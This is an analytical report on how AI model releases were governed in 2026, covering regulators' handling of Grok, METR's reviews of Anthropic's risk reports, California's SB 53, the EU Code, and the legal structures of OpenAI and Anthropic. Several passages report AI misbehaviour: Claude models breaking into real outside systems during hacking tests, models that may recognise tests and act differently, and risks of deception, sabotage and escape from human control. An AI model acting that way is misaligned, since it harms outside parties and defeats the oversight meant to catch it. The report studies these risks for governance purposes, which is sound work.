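The clearer difference is that Nadella and Pichai wanted to launch soon, while Musk reportedly objected to the limits themselves. An executive in a hurry can accept new limits after launch, as Microsoft did. If Musk opposes the safeguards, xAI will add them only when he changes his mind or someone outside the company forces him to. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whom Grok users depicted in degrading images, said that Musk could stop the abuse on his own but had refused. She is in a custody dispute with him and so is not a neutral witness, but he clearly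 controls the company.

Concern about AI in general does not guarantee caution about a particular product. Musk testified against OpenAI in the spring of 2026 that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company.

### Regulators and Grok

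Governments reacted quickly to the Grok images. Within days, India's technology ministry ordered X to review Grok, and Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating. California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations later in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one on January 12, two days before xAI blocked the edits on X. The timing suggests that the threat of enforcement helped persuade xAI to block the edits, but xAI also faced public anger and had already put the tool behind a paywall.

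Formal decisions took much longer. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. Ofcom confirmed in *Freedom of Information request* that it had not yet issued any notice of a breach to X or xAI. In mid-October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it.

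The European case concerns what X did before the images appeared. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, X had submitted three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who has studied how closely X and Grok are connected, argues that Grok was part of X or a related system, so X should have included it.

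Her finding points to a weakness in any rule that relies on a company to assess itself. X could leave Grok out of its reports, and Google could call a model experimental, and in both cases the company's description of its product determined which duties it recognised. The Commission could fix this by ruling that a platform may not leave a built-in service out of its reports, but it had not resolved its investigation by early December 2026.

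An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the rules they already have. In Britain, Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament and a target of the images, has gone to court instead of waiting for Ofcom. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that she asked the court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. Such an order would bind xAI even if Musk opposed the restrictions.

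## What outside reviewers and the law have added

Regulators and courts became involved with Grok only after it had posted the images. That would be too late for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. To prevent such a release, an outsider needs enough information to judge the model beforehand and enough power to make the company wait. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has had more information than most outsiders but has not been able to make a company wait. Governments have some power, but they have mostly used it to make companies publish documents.

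### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), one of the regular reports its policy requires, covers Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as Model 2. In it, the company argued that misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) posed little risk of catastrophe as of July.

Anthropic based this argument on eight claims. It thought its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would help them cause harm unnoticed. It also thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had missed such misalignment.

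METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or veto publication but did neither. The reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

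The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. A simplified formula shows why the reason matters:

risk = *m* × *c* × (1 − *s*),

where *m* is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, *c* is the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and *s* is the chance that the safeguards would stop it. Take invented values of 5% for *m*, 1% for *c* and 50% for *s*. The risk is then 0.025%. If a later model is much more capable and *c* rises to 50%, the risk becomes 1.25%, fifty times higher, although the training and safeguards are as good as before. A low risk that depends on limited ability can therefore disappear with the next model.

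Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, in which case good results would be little reason for confidence. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this problem. It said, among other limitations, that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grew.

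METR used only the internal report, which Anthropic's directors also receive, so its review indicates what the directors could have learned from that report. A director who relied on the report alone would have had no better grounds for ruling out misalignment than METR did. Executives know more, since they can question staff and see how the models behave from day to day, so the review doesn't show that they made a bad decision. They were probably right about the risk in July, but if they had been wrong, they might not have found out using their methods.

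The internal report contained examples, missing from the public version, that made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had evidently written down some unflattering facts for its own leaders while the public got a more reassuring account, which is a different problem from a chief executive misleading the board.

The review also came too late to affect the releases it concerned, because Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, had gone on sale in June. Earlier reviews also came too late. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4 about five months after that model's release. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based some of its confidence on the weeks the model had already spent in public use. That evidence was sensible, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

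Reviewers have had more effect on Anthropic's arguments. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI speeding up research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in response.

Preparing for a review can also reveal facts the company had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Testers had told the model it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that staff found transcripts the search had missed while gathering material for METR in August. These showed that an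 early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in in January. Anthropic's leaders had released Opus 4.6 in February without knowing about it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### Reviewers with desks at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. It also gave them company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish. Reviewers with this access could learn of a danger while the company is still discussing a release, instead of waiting for the finished report.

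Amodei had proposed the arrangement in September, comparing it to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too small and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

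The objection about authority is hard to answer because a bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR can only advise, publish or leave. METR published harsh findings even though Anthropic had a veto, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. But METR did not call the risk high, so this did not test how either side would behave if METR said that a profitable model should not be released.

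Greater access has also made it harder for others to check METR's judgement. Anthropic shared extensive private data for two reviews published on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. That finding had no automatic effect, because Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

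The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company did not want to give other developers information that could help them move faster, which is a reasonable concern in a race. Anthropic let METR say that evidence was missing and describe some of it. But much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

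### Duties in California and Europe

California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice both require companies to assess their models and report on them, though the Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Stage | California's SB 53 | European Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Follow a safety framework, assess the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable |
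| At release | Publish a transparency report on the model | Give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model |
| After release | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Monitor the model, report serious incidents and update the report |
| Routine approval by an official | None | None |

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and comply with its framework, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties if it does not, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). But the company chooses most of what it promises. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the company to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A company can therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change afterwards.

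The California Legislature wrote in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that it intended to create more transparency, and that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care". It did not try to create a licensing system. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems, but the law firm Steptoe noted that the final law requires neither.

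The Hugging Face break-in fell outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it kills or injures someone, and the break-in did neither. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and has since asked for stricter rules, although it had fought the first version of the law.

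European officials have stronger powers. In August 2026, they gained the right to inspect models due for release in the EU, restrict access to the market and fine developers, according to Rep. Lieu's office. But a company doesn't need their permission to release a model. The Commission would have to learn of a danger and choose to act, probably within weeks, since the company may not submit its report until it releases the model.

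European law has also led OpenAI to cover persuasion again, a risk it had dropped from its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025. A year later, OpenAI (2026) listed "harmful manipulation" among the risks in its Frontier Governance Framework. The Code requires developers to assess manipulation, so the company could not leave it out.

Companies can respond to binding rules by promising less in the documents the law covers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused Anthropic of being the first to write a separate, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Flexibility is useful when tests go out of date every few months, but having a separate framework means that Anthropic's better-known policy may contain promises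 that California cannot enforce.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came a few weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The framework required such models to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

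OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

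That clarification came with the release it was supposed to govern. Calvin thought the original wording was clear and accused OpenAI of calling it ambiguous to avoid admitting a breach. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before releasing the model. OpenAI could have done so easily, because SB 53 allows a company to change its framework if it publishes and explains the change. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

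The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently. In February, OpenAI treated the lack of proof that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous as a reason to go ahead. In August, it restricted Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Under the August standard, GPT-5.3-Codex might well have needed the extra safeguards.

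No court or regulator has publicly decided who was right, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The complaint made OpenAI explain its interpretation in public, though a purely voluntary framework might have done the same. A ruling would matter more for later releases, because it would show whether a company can rely on its own reading of a vague rule.

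### Federal review and the lawsuit to stop development

Federal review of new models is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give government testers access to major models before and after release. Rep. Lieu's office noted that in August 2026 the White House was holding more talks with AI executives while it developed a framework for new models. OpenAI also voluntarily notified the White House about Astra that month.

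Such a review can be useful even if its advice isn't binding. Government testers may know about threats they cannot disclose to a company, and officials who hear about a dangerous model early can warn hospitals or power companies. But a developer that dislikes the findings can still release the model. It isn't publicly known whether federal testers persuaded any company to delay a release in 2026.

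OpenAI has asked for more than this. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), the company called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would instead require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, which would help after something had gone wrong.

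Anthropic's own proposal drew criticism. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law. Calvin argued that it would also have made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. He also said Anthropic had supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

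Some opponents have gone to court instead. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that they sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

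An order against all five companies would remove one of their main excuses for not slowing down, because none could overtake the others while it was in force, though developers elsewhere could continue. The plaintiffs face serious legal obstacles. Private parties suing under California's unfair competition law generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm is in the future. A judge might also hesitate to decide national technology policy through a business law.

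The executives' warnings are unusual evidence, since few companies describe their products as a possible threat to humanity. They show that the executives knew of the danger, but not that any particular model is unsafe. Using the warnings in court could also make executives less willing to speak openly.

### Safety cases

Courts and regulators could judge release decisions more easily if companies set out their reasons in a form others could test. Safety cases are meant to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context of use. The context matters because a model that is safe for a few supervised researchers may not be safe for millions of customers.

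In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing documents for training runs, which would cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment. The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in other industries, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour more complex.

Suppose a company claims its model will not attack computers outside its assigned task. As evidence, it reports 300 tests in which the model could have attacked a decoy and never did. The first gap between the claim and the evidence is statistical. If the true chance of an attack in each test is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so the 300 tests are compatible with an attack rate of 1%. At that rate, the model would make about 1,000 attacks if customers gave it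 100,000 similar tasks.

More tests would narrow this gap, but they might not show how the model will behave in real work. The model may have recognised the decoy, or real work may prompt bad behaviour in ways the tests did not. In either case, ten thousand more tests of the same kind would add very little. A good safety case would openly state its assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real work, so that outsiders at least know what to challenge. It would also give separate evidence for that assumption, such as records of how the model behaved in ordinary work.

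Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, thinks it is too early to rely on outsiders to verify such arguments. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' current claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy methods that work, and independent scientists could judge the reviewers as well as the companies.

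Cotra's proposal would help most with the weakness METR found in Anthropic's report, which had a structured argument but thin evidence. It would not settle who decides whether a safety case is good enough. A nuclear regulator can reject an operator's safety case and refuse permission to run the plant. If no AI regulator has that power, the executives who want to release a model will also judge their own staff's case for it.

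## Whether capped-profit and benefit-corporation forms changed decisions

No government official can refuse permission for a new AI model, so only someone inside the company can stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic chose unusual legal forms partly to give that power to people who would not profit from the release. A decision can be attributed to a company's legal form only if the form gave someone power over releases, that person used the power, and the company then did something it would not otherwise have done.

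### The profit cap and the right to stop a launch

OpenAI became a capped-profit company in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors were giving. It set the cap for its first investors at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get whatever the stake earned beyond that. If *I* is the investment and *V* is what the stake would pay without a cap, the investor receives

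min(*V*, 100 × *I*).

If the stake pays $600 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it pays $3 billion, the investor keeps $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion.

Below the cap, investors have the same incentives as in any other company. A launch that raises the value of their stake from $200 million to $300 million earns them $100 million with or without the cap. The cap matters only for very large gains, where it can make a gamble less attractive. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly bring an investor $800 million, while a reckless one has an even chance of bringing $2 billion or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth more, at $1 billion on average. A $1 billion cap reduces that average to $500 million, so the investor should prefer the cautious plan.

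A profit cap determines who gets the surplus if the company becomes enormously profitable. It may therefore make investors slightly less eager for extreme risks, but it gives nobody the right to stop a launch. At OpenAI, that right came from the nonprofit's control of the business, which does not depend on a cap. In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and kept the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. No public record shows that the nonprofit's directors had used their right to stop a model before then. Their strongest action was to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but they had to take him back within days.

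### The bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta was conducting his own. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI dropped the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with both states.

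The officials had this influence because OpenAI began as a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission makes all of humanity its beneficiary.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit owning about a quarter of it. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Both had obtained conditions, which Bonta's office set out in a signed memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025).

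| Condition | What it allows | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | It can replace directors who neglect the mission | It lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares |
| Directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | They can refuse a profitable release without weighing investors' losses | They decide what the mission requires |
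| The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | It can stop a model that passes OpenAI's own thresholds | It has to learn of the danger in time |
| OpenAI gives California 21 days' notice before changing control of the company or its mission | The attorney general can go to court first | The attorney general has no veto |

California can enforce these terms in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. This makes the terms more binding than a voluntary safety framework, which a company can rewrite itself. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

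The mission-only rule may restrict directors less than it appears to. Directors can't oppose a delay on the grounds that it would cost investors money, but they can still argue that a launch serves the mission because the company learns from gradual release or needs to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

To address the overlap between the two boards, California required directors who sit on both to take annual training on the duties they owe to each. The training can remind directors whose interests they serve, but it doesn't give them a source of information other than the company's management.

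### The Safety and Security Committee

On September 15, 2024, the nonprofit's board gave the committee, created about four months earlier, written authority to oversee safety in model development and deployment.

The committee had power over releases before the 2025 agreement. In the memorandum, OpenAI stated that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt a release. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, in line with existing practice. The restructuring made this power harder to remove, because OpenAI must now notify the attorney general before making any material change to it.

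The two delays the committee requested are the best evidence that a legal form affected releases, but it is unclear whether the new form was responsible. By the time of Kolter's testimony in May 2026, the committee had existed for about 17 months under the capped-profit company and six or seven under the benefit corporation. Without dates for the two requests, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which form was in place when the committee made them. Under either form, the requests came from a committee of the nonprofit's board.

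At the time of the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two delays in Kolter's testimony are some evidence against this. They would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI's executives had wanted to launch and the committee had made them wait. A request that executives already agreed with, or that delayed a launch by only a few days, would show little about who was in control.

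On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on aligning language models and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

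His appointment gave the committee a member who understands the technical evidence and has publicly said that developers should slow down when necessary. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify. The committee's role in the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month is unknown, so he is not yet known to have influenced any release decision.

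Christiano may also be the second nonprofit-only director whom OpenAI had agreed to name, though Delaware and California worded this condition differently. Under Delaware's version, he would count if he has no seat on the company's board. California required one "current" nonprofit director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean already a director in October 2025, which would exclude Christiano.

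### Anthropic's trust and the directors it has chosen

Anthropic, which was never a charity, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a parent nonprofit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people. The trust can elect directors because it holds a special share that pays nothing. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

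By the spring of 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the trust's choices as Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, a week after it restricted Claude Mythos, and Kreps resigned in May. The trust's directors therefore held a majority for only a few weeks, starting after Anthropic's best-known decision to hold back a model.

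The trust had still not replaced Kreps in early October. It had elected only three of the six remaining directors, and the company's charter let the chief executive break a tie. The trustees gave up their majority by leaving the seat empty for five months. Trustees worried about losing an important vote would probably have hurried, though a good candidate may have been hard to find.

Two directors chosen by the trust, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. That makes them well placed to learn about a dangerous model. No public record shows that either of them, or any other director chosen by the trust, has opposed a release.

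The trustees come mostly from outside AI. In the autumn of 2026 they were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. After reading the company's listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees may be better than specialists at choosing directors. But Christiano left long ago, so they have to rely on others to tell them whether a test result is alarming.

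Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left Anthropic's trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but his move exposes a gap in the trust's protections. Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, yet the prospect of a senior job there can be worth a great deal.

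### How others can change or overrule the trust

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust called the arrangement "a kind of modest experiment". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), their article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the trust and its powers, as a safeguard against trustees who misuse them. The required majority rises over time because the lawyers expected the need for commitment to grow as the technology became more powerful.

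*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took its title from the possibility that stockholders could override the trust. Anthropic had confirmed that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent but had not published the majority they would need. If a few large investors could reach that majority together, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, was more reassuring because it found that the trust's special share lasted until the trust itself chose to convert it. But loops pointed out that the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public in early October 2026, could still contain a power to dissolve the trust.

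Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing that month. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a new share that gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters and in elections for the directors the trust does not choose. Employees received shares with votes on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

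If he is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to people who work at the company. That protects the trust from a fund that wants faster profits, but less so from a popular chief executive. OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023 and still forced the board to take Altman back, whereas Anthropic's employees could do something similar through a legal procedure.

### What the listing changed

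Anthropic amended the filing in early November, adding third-quarter results and new text about AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains how the filing divides the board.

| Who chooses the director | Seats before the listing | Seats after the listing |
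|---|---|---|
| The trust alone | 4 | 3 |
| The trust, with the consent of a board committee | 0 | 1 |
| Other shareholders | 3 | 3 |

The trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to fill the seventh seat or remove the director who holds it. The trust still names candidates for a majority of the board, as Anthropic stated, but it can be sure of only three seats on its own. The founders control the elections for another three, and the seventh director can break a tie between the two groups.

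Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. Reuters reported that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the nominating committee. The exemption has allowed the founders to limit the trust's influence.

Before Anthropic's IPO filing, the Wall Street Journal wrote that the company's trust could block important decisions, in an article published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026). The trust's power to block a release is at most indirect. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic stated in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and can choose directors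 who will ask hard questions. The pre-listing charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but selling access to a model on Anthropic's own computers is not obviously a transfer.

Trustees who disagreed with a release would have to remove directors and find replacements willing to overrule the chief executive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". Even if they could, finding new directors takes weeks or months, while a company can go from test results to launch in days.

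### Who can enforce a public purpose

xAI shows how little the benefit-corporation label can mean. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a company with a stated public benefit, and it had given up that status by May 2024, as CNBC reported from state records the following year. There was no long public review like OpenAI's, and the change became widely known only when reporters looked. Musk controlled xAI before and after. The status had given nobody else power over a release, and no release is known to have changed when it ended.

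OpenAI had to negotiate for more than a year to change its legal form, because a charity's assets must be used for its charitable purpose and the state can enforce that in court. A benefit corporation, by contrast, is owned by its shareholders, who can remove its public purpose with enough votes.

While the purpose lasts, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over it if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for Anthropic's listing, 2% would be $30 billion. When the company went public, the stake needed to sue therefore fell from one that only a few giant investors could hold to $2 million, which a moderately wealthy person or a small charity could afford.

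The suit remains hard to win because courts rarely interfere with an informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict. Members of the public cannot sue unless they own enough shares. They also cannot easily enforce Anthropic's trust. The critic who questioned the trust's power quotes the lawyers who designed it as saying that the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce it, but these are largely the people it is supposed to restrain.

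In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Musk claimed that his early donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had breached it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and move $150 billion to a charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as "untimely".

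The law gave Musk three years to sue. He sued in 2024, but OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company and taken Microsoft's money in 2019. Because the claims failed on timing, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

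Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone trying to stop a company from slowly abandoning its mission. A donor may not be able to prove a breach after the first small step, and the time to sue may have passed once the change is obvious.

### The case that form mattered

The best argument that legal form matters comes from OpenAI, whose leaders planned in 2024 to free the business from the nonprofit. If OpenAI had been an ordinary company, or a benefit corporation like xAI, no attorney general could have represented humanity as the beneficiary, and the plan would probably have gone ahead. Instead, the nonprofit kept control, and a committee answerable to it, which has obtained two delays, kept the right to stop a release.

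The power to halt a launch can also affect decisions without being used. Executives who know that Kolter's committee has this power have reason to finish the tests before asking for its approval, and they may never propose a release they expect it to reject. This influence would not appear in the public record, so a lack of vetoes does not show that the power has no effect.

Legal form can also make it safer for directors to be cautious. Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors might have distrusted Musk in 2022 but had to consider an offer far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a benefit corporation could have weighed the effect on the public as well. The same freedom would help a director who wanted to hold back a profitable model. Anthropic also warned its new shareholders that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect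 the outcome" of votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They still bought $81.3 billion of stock in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors who accept those terms have weak grounds to complain if the company delays a model's release.

### Founders, money and competition

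Founders who worry about AI are more likely both to set up an unusual structure, such as a trust, and to hold back a model, so the two can go together without one causing the other. Anthropic delayed its first chatbot in 2022, before its trust existed. It restricted Mythos when the trust's directors were not a majority of the board, and nothing published suggests that the trustees asked for the restriction. Google held back Meena and later launched Bard without changing its legal form.

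Financial incentives can weaken a company's mission even when the law protects it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way a company can abandon ethical standards that most of its owners share. Suppose a buyer offers a high price for a company and plans to drop a costly safety practice. Each small shareholder may value the practice but knows that one sale will not determine whether it continues, so they all sell. The directors of a benefit corporation can resist such a buyer, as in Gadinis's example.

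*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not prevent a drift towards profit, because the people who supply a company's money and talent can push it that way whatever their formal rights. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had all the votes it needed but still faced this kind of pressure.

Anthropic's commitments may create the same pressure more gradually. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). By November, Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Google and the computing suppliers could influence a release without having a vote on it. If a delay threatened the revenue needed to pay for the chips, even directors with no shares would have to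 consider whether Anthropic could survive it, because a bankrupt company could not pursue its mission.

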